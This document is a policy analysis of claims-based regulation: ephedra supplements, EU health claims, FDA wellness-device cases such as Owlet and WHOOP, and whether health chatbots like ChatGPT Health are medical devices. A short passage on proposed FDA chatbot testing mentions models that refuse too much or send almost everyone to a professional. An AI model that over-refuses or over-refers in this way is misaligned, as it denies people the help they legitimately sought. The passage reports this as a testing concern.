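| June 1997 | FDA proposes warnings, a seven-day limit on use, and doses below 8 mg a serving and 24 mg a day |
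| July 1999 | GAO shares the safety concern but criticizes the evidence for the dose and duration limits |
| April 2000 | FDA withdraws those limits |
| February 2003 | A RAND Corporation review identifies 21 serious cases with no other likely explanation |
| December 30, 2003 | FDA announces a ban |
| April 12, 2004 | The ban takes effect |
| August 2006 | A federal appeals court upholds the ban |
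| May 14, 2007 | The Supreme Court declines to hear the case |

The FDA's action against ephedra was the first use of DSHEA's safety provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The provision the FDA chose required it to show that ephedra supplements presented an "unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people used them as the label recommended, or in the ordinary way if the label gave no directions. The agency interpreted this to mean that the known and reasonably likely risks outweighed the benefits. It did not have to prove that ephedra had injured any particular person, but the government bore the burden of proof throughout.

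That burden was hard to meet because companies had never had to run trials. The FDA thought it would be unethical to sponsor trials itself after many reports of serious harm. For low doses, it relied on the pharmacologist Mario Inchiosa, who extrapolated from studies of epinephrine, a related and more potent stimulant. He concluded that even 9 mg of ephedrine alkaloids a day might be dangerous.

Nutraceutical Corporation, defending products with a recommended dose of 10 mg a day or less, persuaded a district court in Utah that this evidence was too weak. The court also held that weighing benefits would force companies to prove their products worked. The appeals court reversed on both points, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach*. The appeals court found that the FDA had gathered the evidence itself and had never asked companies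 to demonstrate a benefit. Industry groups still disliked the risk-benefit test because regulators mainly use it for drugs, according to Nutraceuticals World's *Battle Against Risk Benefits Continues* (2007).

Changing the claims would have done little to make ephedra safer. In 2003 the FDA sent warning letters to 26 firms over unsubstantiated claims about athletic performance. A firm could delete those claims and still sell the same stimulant for energy.

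Claims did matter when the FDA weighed the benefits of ephedrine supplements against their risks. The best evidence of a benefit was for modest, short-term weight loss, which the FDA considered too small to justify a risk of stroke. It continued to allow ephedrine in over-the-counter asthma drugs, with dose limits and warnings, because treating asthma was enough of a benefit to make the risk acceptable, even though claiming to treat a disease usually gets a supplement seller into trouble.

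DSHEA had a separate safety rule and the courts enforced it, as the law's defenders can fairly point out, but the ephedra ban took effect almost seven years after the first proposal. General Nutrition Centers, the largest specialty retailer, had already stopped selling ephedra in 2003, and Illinois had banned it the same year. A 2006 law later fixed part of the information problem by requiring companies to report serious adverse events to the FDA. Classifying products by their marketing claims was no substitute for that information, because it had put ephedra in the same category as vitamin C.

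### Prior approval in the European Union

The European Union requires companies to get claims approved before using them. Regulation 1924/2006, which has applied since July 2007, covers what Americans call structure/function claims as well as claims about reducing the risk of disease. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority assess the evidence, and the European Commission decides whether to authorize the claim.

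Member states submitted roughly 44,000 claims about the body's ordinary functions, which the Commission condensed into a list of about 4,600. In May 2012 it authorized 222 claims, covering about 500 entries on the list. About 2,000 entries, mostly on botanicals, were still on hold. About one in five of the remaining entries had passed, which suggests that many claims on the market had lacked good evidence.

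Botanicals were difficult because EU law allows companies to register some herbal medicines on the basis of long traditional use, while a food claim generally needs human studies. The same plant could face a stricter test of effectiveness as a food than as a medicine. The Commission paused the assessments in 2010 and has never settled the question. Many pending claims stayed in use under transitional rules. In April 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Novel Nutriology, a German company that had advertised saffron and melon extracts for mood and stress. Its claims were neither authorized nor covered by the transitional rules.

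It is hard to tell whether evasion fell, because there is no comparable count of illegal claims from before 2007. But it did not stop, since member states found several hundred offers of supplements with medicinal claims when they checked online food sellers together in 2017.

Approval also does not ensure that buyers draw the right conclusion. European companies may say that the omega-3 fatty acids EPA and DHA "contribute to the normal function of the heart" if the product supplies enough of them. The evidence for that claim has passed a scientific review, unlike that for "supports heart health" on an American bottle. A shopper worried about heart attacks could easily read both claims the same way.

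### Keeping DSHEA or changing it

Many American consumers would oppose a European system. The FDA received more than 48,000 comments on ephedra, and more than 13,000 opposed a ban, saying further restrictions would infringe on personal choice. Others argued that obesity was more dangerous than the supplements, or that a ban would enrich drug companies. More than 41,000 of the comments were form letters, so they are better evidence of organized campaigning than of public opinion. The argument about choice still deserves an answer, even if a trade group paid to send the letters.

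The argument for consumer choice is persuasive for a low-risk product such as saw palmetto, which an adult may reasonably want to try even though it is unproven. The argument was much weaker for ephedra, because Metabolife's customers had to choose without seeing the company's call records.

The industry's best argument is that companies would struggle to recover the cost of trials. Nobody can patent St John's wort itself, so a company that paid for a large trial would also be paying for its competitors' evidence. Under a drug-style approval system, many herbs would probably disappear from shops without anyone having tested them. Europe's long delay over botanicals lends this some support, and the folic acid episode shows that prior review can also suppress good advice.

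Critics have proposed changes well short of drug approval. The most modest is mandatory product listing. Senator Richard Durbin introduced bills in 2022 and 2024 that would have required companies to give the FDA each supplement's name, ingredients, label and claims for a public database. The Council for Responsible Nutrition supported listing, while the Natural Products Association and AHPA opposed it. Opponents said that it would burden honest companies, that dishonest ones would ignore it, and that it could lead to a requirement for approval before sale.

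Dishonest sellers might well ignore a listing requirement, but that would make them easier to prosecute, because officials could show that a product was missing from the list without arguing about what its label implied. Listing would not show whether a product works, but it still seems worthwhile because officials need to see the claims to apply the claims-based line.

Other critics want more control over claims. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, praised the FDA for limiting weakly supported health claims after *Pearson* (CSPI). The Inspector General's proposal to let the FDA review companies' evidence would go further than listing, because it would also cover structure/function claims. Companies could still sell products before any review, but they would have a reason to have their evidence ready.

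### When a claims-based line works for supplements

Classifying products by their marketing claims suits supplements whose ingredients are safe at the doses people take, since a false claim then mostly wastes buyers' money. It works better when the product is unfamiliar and buyers learn about it mainly from the seller, because deleting a claim then removes much of the false expectation. Officials also need to know what is on sale and be able to ask for the evidence behind the claims.

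The line works badly for stimulants and other ingredients that can injure people whatever the label says. It also does little for a product like fish oil, which many people already associate with preventing heart attacks. It protects buyers least when they have the disease the seller avoided naming, especially if they take the supplement instead of a treatment that works.

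## Wellness software and medical devices

Before chatbots became common, makers of fitness trackers and health apps faced a choice much like the supplement seller's. A wristband sold for better sleep is usually a wellness product, while the same wristband sold for diagnosing a sleep disorder is a medical device. The device rules also depend more on how a product works than the supplement rules do, although the FDA has been inconsistent about how much this matters.

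### The Cures Act exclusion

The legal definition of a device, read literally, could include an app that coaches people to lose weight, because the app is meant to affect the body. In December 2016 Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act. The Act excluded several kinds of software, including programs for hospital administration and electronic patient records, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. It also excluded software intended "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", as long as its purpose is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition.

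This exclusion resembles DSHEA's exemption for structure/function claims, but developers do not have to notify the FDA or include a disclaimer. The FTC still expects them to have evidence for their advertising claims.

The word "unrelated" is strict, however. People exercise partly to avoid heart disease, so an honest description of a fitness app could easily relate it to a disease. The FDA therefore declines to enforce the device rules against many low-risk products that the exclusion doesn't cover.

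### The two tests for a wellness product

The FDA explains this approach in *General Wellness* (2026), the current version of its general wellness policy, which applies to hardware as well as software. If a company intends a product only for general wellness, and the product presents a low risk to users and other people, the FDA does not intend to examine whether it is a device or whether the company follows the device rules.

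Under the first test, a company may make claims about topics such as fitness, stress, sleep or concentration if they don't mention a disease. A claim may also mention a chronic disease if experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle helps with it. For example, a company may say that its app for tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but not that the app treats an anxiety disorder. This is more lenient than the rule for health claims on supplements.

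The second test depends mostly on what the product does. A product fails if it pierces the skin, has to be implanted, or uses technology that could be dangerous without specific controls. The FDA also recommends considering whether it already regulates similar products. A company that sells a skin laser to improve people's confidence is making a wellness claim, but the laser fails however the company advertises it, because it can burn skin and eyes.

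The FDA is less strict about inaccurate information. It acknowledges that an app for recording workouts may be inaccurate, but considers the app low-risk when the company makes no disease claims. So the risk test for this kind of harm also depends partly on what the seller claims.

Companies whose products qualify as wellness products also escape the FDA's rules on reporting injuries. *Bridging the Regulatory Divide* (Kelshiker, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) connects this gap with the Fitbit Ionic smartwatch. Fitbit recalled the watch in 2022, after more than 100 reports, because its battery could overheat and burn people. A battery fault is not really a medical problem, and other agencies regulate consumer goods. Still, without mandatory reports the FDA may learn of problems late, as it did with ephedra.

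### Evidence of intended use

Both the statute and the wellness policy depend on intended use, which the FDA defines for devices in 21 CFR 801.4. The current text, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. Officials can infer that intent from what those people say, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances can include customers using the product, with the company's knowledge, for a purpose the company does not advertise.

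In practice, objective intent is often a matter of labeling and marketing, as Kelshiker and colleagues describe it, but the regulation is broader. Some companies wanted it to be narrower. When the FDA amended it in 2021, one commenter argued that only promotional claims should count. The FDA replied in the Federal Register (2021) by quoting four Supreme Court justices who had pointed out that the statute "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'". The justices were dissenting in a tobacco case and the majority had left the question open, so the quotation has limited authority. But the FDA's reading fits the statute's wording better than the commenter's does.

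The 2021 amendment also removed a sentence that seemed to make a manufacturer responsible for a use merely because the company knew about it, according to the FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*. The sentence had alarmed device companies because doctors often use devices in ways that the FDA has not authorized. Under the amended regulation, a firm is not regarded as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers are using or prescribing its device that way.

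This protection covers only devices that the FDA has authorized or has exempted from premarket notification, its usual review for moderate-risk devices, and it mentions only health care providers. A company that sells an unreviewed wellness band and knows that customers use it to monitor a disease therefore cannot rely on the protection. The FDA can use the company's knowledge as evidence that the band is a device, though that knowledge alone would not necessarily make it one.

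### Owlet's baby monitor

Owlet, a Utah company, sold the Smart Sock, a monitor that wrapped around a baby's foot and measured heart rate and blood oxygen. It alerted parents if a reading left a preset range. The FDA had been telling Owlet since 2016 that the sock was a medical device and did not qualify as a general wellness product, but Owlet kept selling it without authorization.

In October 2021 the FDA explained in *Warning Letter Owlet Baby Care, Inc.* (2021) that a product measuring pulse and oxygen is a device when the company intends it to identify a slow heartbeat or low oxygen and sound an alarm. The agency quoted shop listings that named no disease but promised to tell parents when "your baby needs your attention".

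The Smart Sock's function decided this case, although the FDA used the listings to show what that function was. The FDA's examples of wellness products include a monitor that measures the same two things in hikers. The Smart Sock differed because it had an alarm that parents would take as a sign of danger. In its public response, Owlet (2021) also took the objection to be about both marketing and functionality.

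Owlet stopped selling the Smart Sock in the United States. It pointed out that the letter identified no safety concerns and that it had sold more than a million of the monitors, Michelle Marchante reported in the Miami Herald. Both points were fair, but the FDA objected that Owlet had never submitted the product for review. In 2022 the company launched a replacement that still tracked heart rate but sent alerts only about sleep quality, according to the law firm Finnegan. Owlet had changed what the product did as well as how the company described it.

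Owlet applied to bring the alarms back in December 2022 through the De Novo process, for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Owlet Dream Sock* describes the evidence. Researchers compared the sock with a hospital-grade monitor on 35 babies at home. They tested low oxygen levels on 18 adults, because lowering a baby's oxygen on purpose would be unethical. In a study of 66 newborns in intensive care, the specificity of the alarms was 100% for a slow heartbeat and 99.86% for low oxygen, so false alarms should be rare. The summary gives no matching figure for missed episodes, which many parents would care about more.

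The FDA also worried that a false alarm could lead to unnecessary medical care, and that parents who trusted the sock too much might not seek help for a baby with obvious symptoms. Owlet therefore had to test whether caregivers could understand the readings and knew what to do next. In a simulation, all 20 participants responded correctly to the alerts.

The FDA authorized the Dream Sock in 2023. Its label still says it is "not intended to diagnose, cure, treat, alleviate, or prevent any disease or condition", nearly the same disclaimer that appears on vitamin bottles. Because the disclaimer appears even on a product the FDA has reviewed, a parent could not tell from it whether anyone had tested the alarms.

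The FDA closed the matter in its *Closeout Letter Owlet Baby Care, Inc.* (2024). Owlet now sells the Dream Sock over the counter and a second monitor, BabySat, by prescription, and it uses the FDA's authorization to distinguish itself from rivals. Owlet (2026) reported revenue of $33.9 million for the second quarter of 2026, up almost 30% from a year earlier. The review took time, but it evidently did not destroy the market for the product.

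### AI claims that went beyond an exemption

Some companies accept that their product is a device but choose a category with few requirements. SeniorLife Technologies, in Washington state, registered its app SeniorLife.AI as "measuring exercise equipment", a category that is normally exempt from premarket notification. The FDA had not cleared the app, and registration did not mean that the agency agreed with the company's choice.

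*Warning Letter SeniorLife Technologies, Inc.* (2025) followed an FDA inspection in March 2025. The company's website promoted a five-minute iPad test that followed the user's gaze "to detect early signs of Alzheimer's". It also offered a "quick pre-diagnosis" and AI models that would recommend therapies. The FDA decided that these were diagnostic uses, which the exemption for exercise equipment did not cover.

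SeniorLife's app store pages also carried the FDA's logo and the false claim "FDA Approved". An older person worried about dementia could easily have relied on that claim.

The FDA drew most of its evidence from the company's words. But even if the company had removed "Alzheimer's" from its website, the gaze test would still have had no obvious connection to exercise, so changing the wording alone might not have kept the product exempt.

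Exer Labs, a Denver company, had received a similar letter six months earlier, and in its case the company's wording was more clearly decisive. In *Warning Letter Exer Labs, Inc.* (2025), the FDA quoted the company's invitation to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (disorders of the muscles and skeleton). Exer also advertised screening for patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. Software that measured a patient's movements during rehabilitation could have fallen within the exemption, but Exer advertised its software for diagnosis.

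### WHOOP's blood pressure estimates

WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, introduced a feature called Blood Pressure Insights in 2025. After the user calibrates the band with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, the software estimates their blood pressure each morning from measurements such as heart rate and blood flow during sleep. WHOOP presented the feature as a way to understand sleep and performance, and added disclaimers.

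The FDA met with WHOOP twice in May and sent a warning letter on July 14 (*Warning Letter WHOOP, Inc.*, 2025). It argued that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so WHOOP's blood pressure feature was a device even if the company never mentioned a disease. The FDA also cited a gauge that colored readings green, yellow or orange, and the company's promise of "medical-grade" insights. It considered the disclaimers ineffective because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

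The FDA added that the feature would fail the low-risk test anyway, because someone with hypertension might get a falsely low estimate and feel reassured. If a doctor then measured a high value, both might attribute it to nerves, and the patient could go untreated. The FDA cited no evidence that WHOOP's estimates were inaccurate, but it was right that users would struggle to notice errors, since hypertension often causes no symptoms.

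WHOOP replied that it did not intend the feature for diagnosis and that the Cures Act excluded it. Its chief executive, Will Ahmed, complained that the FDA had declined to review all the details, according to Athletech News' *FDA Warns Whoop on Blood Pressure*. In August WHOOP refused to disable the feature (Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning*, 2025). It also told customers that it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's later article, *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

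In *WHOOP, There It Is*, the consultant Blythe Karow criticized both the FDA and WHOOP. Karow argued that, by the FDA's reasoning, a bathroom scale would be a medical device because weight is associated with obesity. This is a good objection to the phrase "inherently associated", which would leave little of the Cures Act exclusion if the FDA applied it consistently. But a badly wrong weight is easier to notice than a badly wrong blood pressure estimate. Karow also thought that WHOOP's use of the term "medical-grade" had badly damaged its case, and that the company weakened it further by selling the feature in the same subscription tier as functions the FDA had cleared.

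The government was in an awkward position. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had told a House committee in June that he wanted all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). But the FDA had cleared the first wearable blood pressure monitor only days before it wrote to WHOOP, according to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025). If WHOOP could sell its estimates without review, other companies would have less reason to seek clearance.

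### The January 2026 revision

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its policy so that a noninvasive wearable can estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation and still be a general wellness product. The company must intend the estimates solely for wellness and must not offer them as a substitute for an authorized device. If the values look like those that doctors use, the company must have validated them. The table gives the main distinctions in the FDA's text.

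| Feature | Can be general wellness | Not general wellness |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Validated estimates shown with sleep and pulse data | Readings for diagnosing or managing hypertension |
| Blood glucose | Validated estimates from an optical sensor, for wellness only | Estimates from microneedles that pierce the skin |
| Accuracy claims | Values that the company has validated | "Medical grade", or equivalent to a clinical device |
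| Notifications | A suggestion that seeing a professional may be helpful | Naming a disease or calling a reading abnormal |

Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the FDA's treatment of blood pressure as a departure from its earlier position. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says the agency did not revise its policies wholesale. Both law firms are right, because the FDA kept its two tests but now reaches a different conclusion about blood pressure. In July 2025 it wrote that estimating blood pressure was "not a low-risk function", but six months later it gave a wristband that does this as an example of a low-risk product.

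Some of the glucose cases still depend on function. The FDA describes a microneedle sensor that a company sells to show how people respond to different foods. The company warns that people with diabetes or prediabetes should not use it. The claims pass the first test, but the product fails the second because the needles pierce the skin. An optical sensor with the same claims could pass both tests.

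The rule on notifications seems harder to justify. Suppose a wellness band estimates that its owner's blood pressure is dangerously high. The company may suggest that a medical evaluation could be helpful, but the band loses its wellness status if the company names hypertension or calls the reading abnormal. As with supplement labels, the company benefits from being vague, and here that could make the user less likely to get help.

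WHOOP's dispute ended under the new policy. On June 17, 2026, the FDA wrote in its *Closeout Letter WHOOP, Inc.* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified". It cited the revised guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labeling, but did not list the changes or say that the feature was not a device. In January, Karow had found that WHOOP seemed to have removed only the claims of "medical" or "clinical grade", though the company may have changed more by June.

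The 2025 letter was therefore based on what the feature does, while the outcome probably depended on wording and a change of policy. The feature still estimates blood pressure, and a falsely low number could still reassure a person with hypertension. Validation should make such errors less common, but a company can rely on its own tests without first showing them to the FDA.

The FDA had been more careful with Owlet, where it treated missed episodes and excessive trust as risks to health and required tests for both. The three risk questions in its wellness policy mainly concern physical dangers such as needles, implants and lasers. They work reasonably well for a step counter but could miss the main danger of software that gives people wrong information about their health. The revised guidance also does not specifically address AI products such as wellness chatbots, as the Congressional Research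 Service noted in *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026).

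## Health chatbots and their intended use

On January 7, 2026, the day after the FDA revised its wellness policy, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health conversations inside ChatGPT. OpenAI says it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. If the FDA accepts that description, OpenAI can offer health advice without first showing the agency that the advice is safe. Some lawyers think the FDA should look beyond that description and consider how people use the product.

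### What OpenAI says and what users ask

People can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal to ChatGPT Health, so that its answers draw on their own data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the product can help them understand test results, prepare for appointments, plan their diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. One of the company's sample questions is "How's my cholesterol trending?" OpenAI first released the product to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

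In the announcement, OpenAI describes the product as supporting medical care rather than replacing it, and as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This resembles the second sentence of the supplement disclaimer, but the company chose its own words. It left out prevention, which is part of the legal definition of a device. Someone who asks about a cholesterol trend and then about diet is quite likely trying to prevent heart disease, although the FDA's wellness policy allows some lifestyle advice of that kind.

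OpenAI analyzed de-identified conversations and found that more than 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The figure covers all of ChatGPT before the launch and doesn't separate questions about exercise from questions about symptoms. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reported that OpenAI's marketing material showed users asking for exercise routines and for ways to relieve symptoms. Asking how to relieve a symptom is very close to asking for treatment. Because OpenAI chose the symptom example itself, it is better evidence of intended use than customers' habits are.

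The company also said that more than 260 physicians had helped it shape the model's answers, including "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". That is a sensible precaution, but it is awkward to say about a product that is supposedly not medical, because deciding how soon a sick person needs care is a large part of a triage nurse's job.

### The argument that ChatGPT Health is a device

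In May 2026 Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center and a Harvard law student, argued that the disclaimer does not keep ChatGPT Health outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Their reasoning, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A product that meets the legal definition of a device falls under the FDA's authority, and its manufacturer is responsible for complying.
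2. A product meets the definition if its maker intends even one of its functions for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.
3. The FDA can infer that intention from any relevant source, including the product's design and the company's knowledge of how customers use it.
4. People will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about, say, a lingering cough, and OpenAI knows that they ask it about their health.
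5. OpenAI has not built in restrictions that would stop them, and leaving those out is a choice about the product's design.
6. The intended use of ChatGPT Health therefore includes diagnosis, which makes it a device.

The first three premises are sound. They follow the FDA's regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, and the agency relied on the same reading in its letters to Owlet and WHOOP. The second premise needs a small qualification, because the FDA would regulate only ChatGPT's diagnostic function.

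Martin and Peile assume the fourth premise. That seems fair because so many people already ask ChatGPT about their health, but the FDA would want evidence about this product.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A search engine doesn't stop anyone from looking up a cough either, and few people would call it a medical device. Martin and Peile answer that a chatbot differs from older sites such as WebMD because it tailors its output to the user's own records, so the output looks like medical judgment applied to that person. The difference is real, but it concerns what ChatGPT Health does, and the argument would be stronger if it started there. OpenAI itself advertises that the product explains a user's test results in light of her medical history, so the FDA would not need to prove that anyone was misusing it.

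Even that version might not persuade the current FDA. The FDA no longer objects to WHOOP's blood pressure estimates, so it may well accept an explanation of a blood test that a doctor has already ordered.

### Why knowing about a use is not the same as intending it

OpenAI's most obvious reply is that it knows people ask for diagnoses but does not intend them to. The FDA's 2021 amendment gives this reply some support, as does the courts' suggestion that customers' behavior does not establish a product's intended use by itself unless the use in question predominates.

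The FDA could hardly meet that standard for ChatGPT as a whole. ChatGPT runs on a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, including ones its developer does not advertise. People use it for homework, programming and letters to landlords as well as for medical questions. The standard would be much easier to meet for ChatGPT Health, because everyone who opens it wants something related to health. They may not all want a diagnosis, but the FDA could also rely on the product's design and marketing. By putting health in a separate space, OpenAI protected users' privacy but probably weakened its legal position.

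Relying too heavily on what a company knows could also discourage research. OpenAI studied its users' conversations and published the result. If the FDA treated that figure as proof of intent, other developers would have a reason to avoid similar studies, much as supplement companies have little reason to run trials that the FTC could later quote against them. A better rule would be based on what a company could reasonably have foreseen, so that it gained no advantage from ignorance.

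Martin and Peile also say that the FDA should be obligated to act, which current law does not require. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about lethal injection drugs, the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review the FDA's decisions not to enforce the law. So even if ChatGPT Health meets the legal definition of a device, the FDA can decline to treat it as one.

### The view that wellness chatbots are not devices

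Other writers deny that these chatbots do anything medical. *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that mental health chatbots offer general coping skills, mindfulness exercises and ways of reframing thoughts, without claiming to treat any specific condition. Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot named Ash, told the FDA that its aim was "general wellness by making mental health support more accessible". The article contrasted such products with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that the FDA regulates as devices because their makers present them as treatments.

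Reason also warned about cost. It put a device company's annual registration fee at $11,423, before the cost of testing and reporting. OpenAI could easily afford the fee, but the testing could well stop a small company whose users include people who cannot find or afford a therapist.

This description of how the claims-based line works is mostly right. But the article then praises the chatbots for doing what it has just said they don't do, reporting that one of them, Therabot, reduced depressive symptoms by 51% and lowered many users' anxiety from moderate to mild. Those results may be a reason to keep such products on the market, but they also give reason to think that people with depression will use them as treatment. Some supplement companies similarly use disease studies to support mild claims.

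The evidence for Ash is weaker. Its developers found that 72% of users in a ten-week study reported less loneliness, but Reason gave no figures for a comparison group, and lonely people often feel better after ten weeks anyway.

Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* takes the opposite view, arguing that language models regularly work as mental health tools however their developers label them. The research institute also accuses many developers of deliberately choosing words such as "wellness" and "companionship" to avoid device rules. That motive is hard to prove from outside a company, and a developer could honestly think of its product as a companion. The institute's claim about use matters more, because bad advice poses the same risk to someone with depression whatever the developer's motive.

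### The FDA's 2025 advisory committee

The FDA asked outside experts about these products on November 6, 2025, at a meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. Its briefing document, *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), reports that the agency had by then authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. It had authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices of any kind, mostly for prescription use. Tens of thousands of mental health apps were on sale, and most commercial products were wellness apps that the FDA had not reviewed.

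The agency acknowledged that users may not know the difference between a wellness app and a device. It also listed software that it considers a device but does not regulate in practice, because the risk is low. One such program gives people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" coping technique when they feel more anxious than usual. So a company can sometimes name an illness in describing its product and still avoid review if the product does very little.

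The FDA described demanding standards of evidence for products that do more. People in behavioral health trials often improve on a placebo, so researchers typically compare the app with a sham version that looks and feels the same but lacks the therapeutic part. The FDA would also want to know whether a chatbot therapist was meant for one condition or several. A company can avoid these demands, at least until the agency objects, by leaving the condition out of its product's description.

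The committee saw promise in the technology. According to ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025), members also stressed how easily people are influenced by what an AI system tells them and how hard it is to watch for suicidal thoughts. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, the trade publication MedTech Dive reported. He also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health.

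These warnings applied best to products outside the committee's agenda. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, a figure the law firm Steptoe cites in *The Weekly Inference*. The FDA had a legal reason to limit the agenda, since the committee advises it on devices. But this limit meant that the experts spent the day on a kind of product that hardly existed instead of the kind the public was using.

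### The two axes of the 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published a paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. According to the agency's page for the paper, it is not guidance and changes no policy. It also does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The FDA proposed to judge a function's risk by how independently it acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone.

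A heart disease risk score, for example, is information, while telling a patient to seek emergency care directs an action. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, relays more of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy carries little risk, but advising someone whether to go to the hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust an insulin dose, carries a lot, even though the software only produces text.

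Under this approach, careful wording would help a developer much less than it helps a supplement seller. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that, in the FDA's view, an output can direct action without using words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive. The FDA rejected a verb-based test for supplement claims in 2000 for much the same reason.

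The agency also raised problems that a printed label doesn't have. A conversation may start with general information and drift toward instructions, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The same answer may be riskier for patients than for doctors, because patients may be less able to tell when it is wrong. A chatbot can also do harm by sending too few people to hospital or too many. Sending too many is a practical concern, since the models that Reis and colleagues tested told almost everyone to see a professional.

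#### Which products the paper covers

The framework applies only to devices, and the FDA did not say which chatbots are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue that will be critically important for many developers. The FDA acknowledged only that companies use generative AI in health care for many purposes, "some or all of which may not be functions" that it oversees.

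This is a serious gap. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he can safely wait until morning. That answer would score high on both axes if the chatbot were a device, but otherwise the FDA would have no reason to score it. The proposed test depends on what the product does, but a company can influence whether the test applies by how it describes the product.

The FDA could narrow the gap without a new law by treating a function that directs serious medical decisions as strong evidence that the developer intends a medical use. The law firm Hall Render already advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions, as well as their own claims, when deciding whether their product is a device. That advice is sensible, though it is not FDA policy.

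#### How the FDA would test a chatbot

The FDA would test the finished product rather than the underlying model alone. It compared the process to the way medicine trains and examines doctors. A developer would first run the chatbot through standard tests of its knowledge and behavior, then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running it in a clinic without letting it affect anyone's care. Not every product would need a clinical trial.

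One of the proposed tests, which Innolitics calls scope maintenance, would measure whether a chatbot stays within its stated purpose during a long conversation or when a user pushes it. A chatbot that refuses too much would also fail. The test would be a good way to settle the dispute over ChatGPT Health, because it would show how often a product "not intended for diagnosis" gives a diagnosis. However, a company whose disclaimer keeps its product out of the device category would never have to run the test.

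The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitored it closely afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly favors the idea and correctly argues that a study of one version is weak evidence about the next. Lenz is more doubtful because the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to go through with it. Monitoring also works best when someone notices the harm, and a person who delays treatment because of a chatbot's advice may never connect the two. Their doctor won't either unless they mention the chatbot.

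### Comments and later developments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the two axes as a way to think about risk. But the Chamber, whose members include makers of foundation models, also asked the FDA not to use "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. In effect, businesses accept a test based on function as long as it isn't used to determine which developers are subject to it.

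Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned about blame. They wanted the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They have an obvious interest in this, since doctors and hospitals may have to pay for a patient's injury if developers don't, but they are right that a hospital usually cannot inspect a model it has bought.

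Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Companies could then no longer avoid oversight by describing their products carefully. But the rules would also cover products with little connection to medicine, and Congress would probably have to give the FDA new powers.

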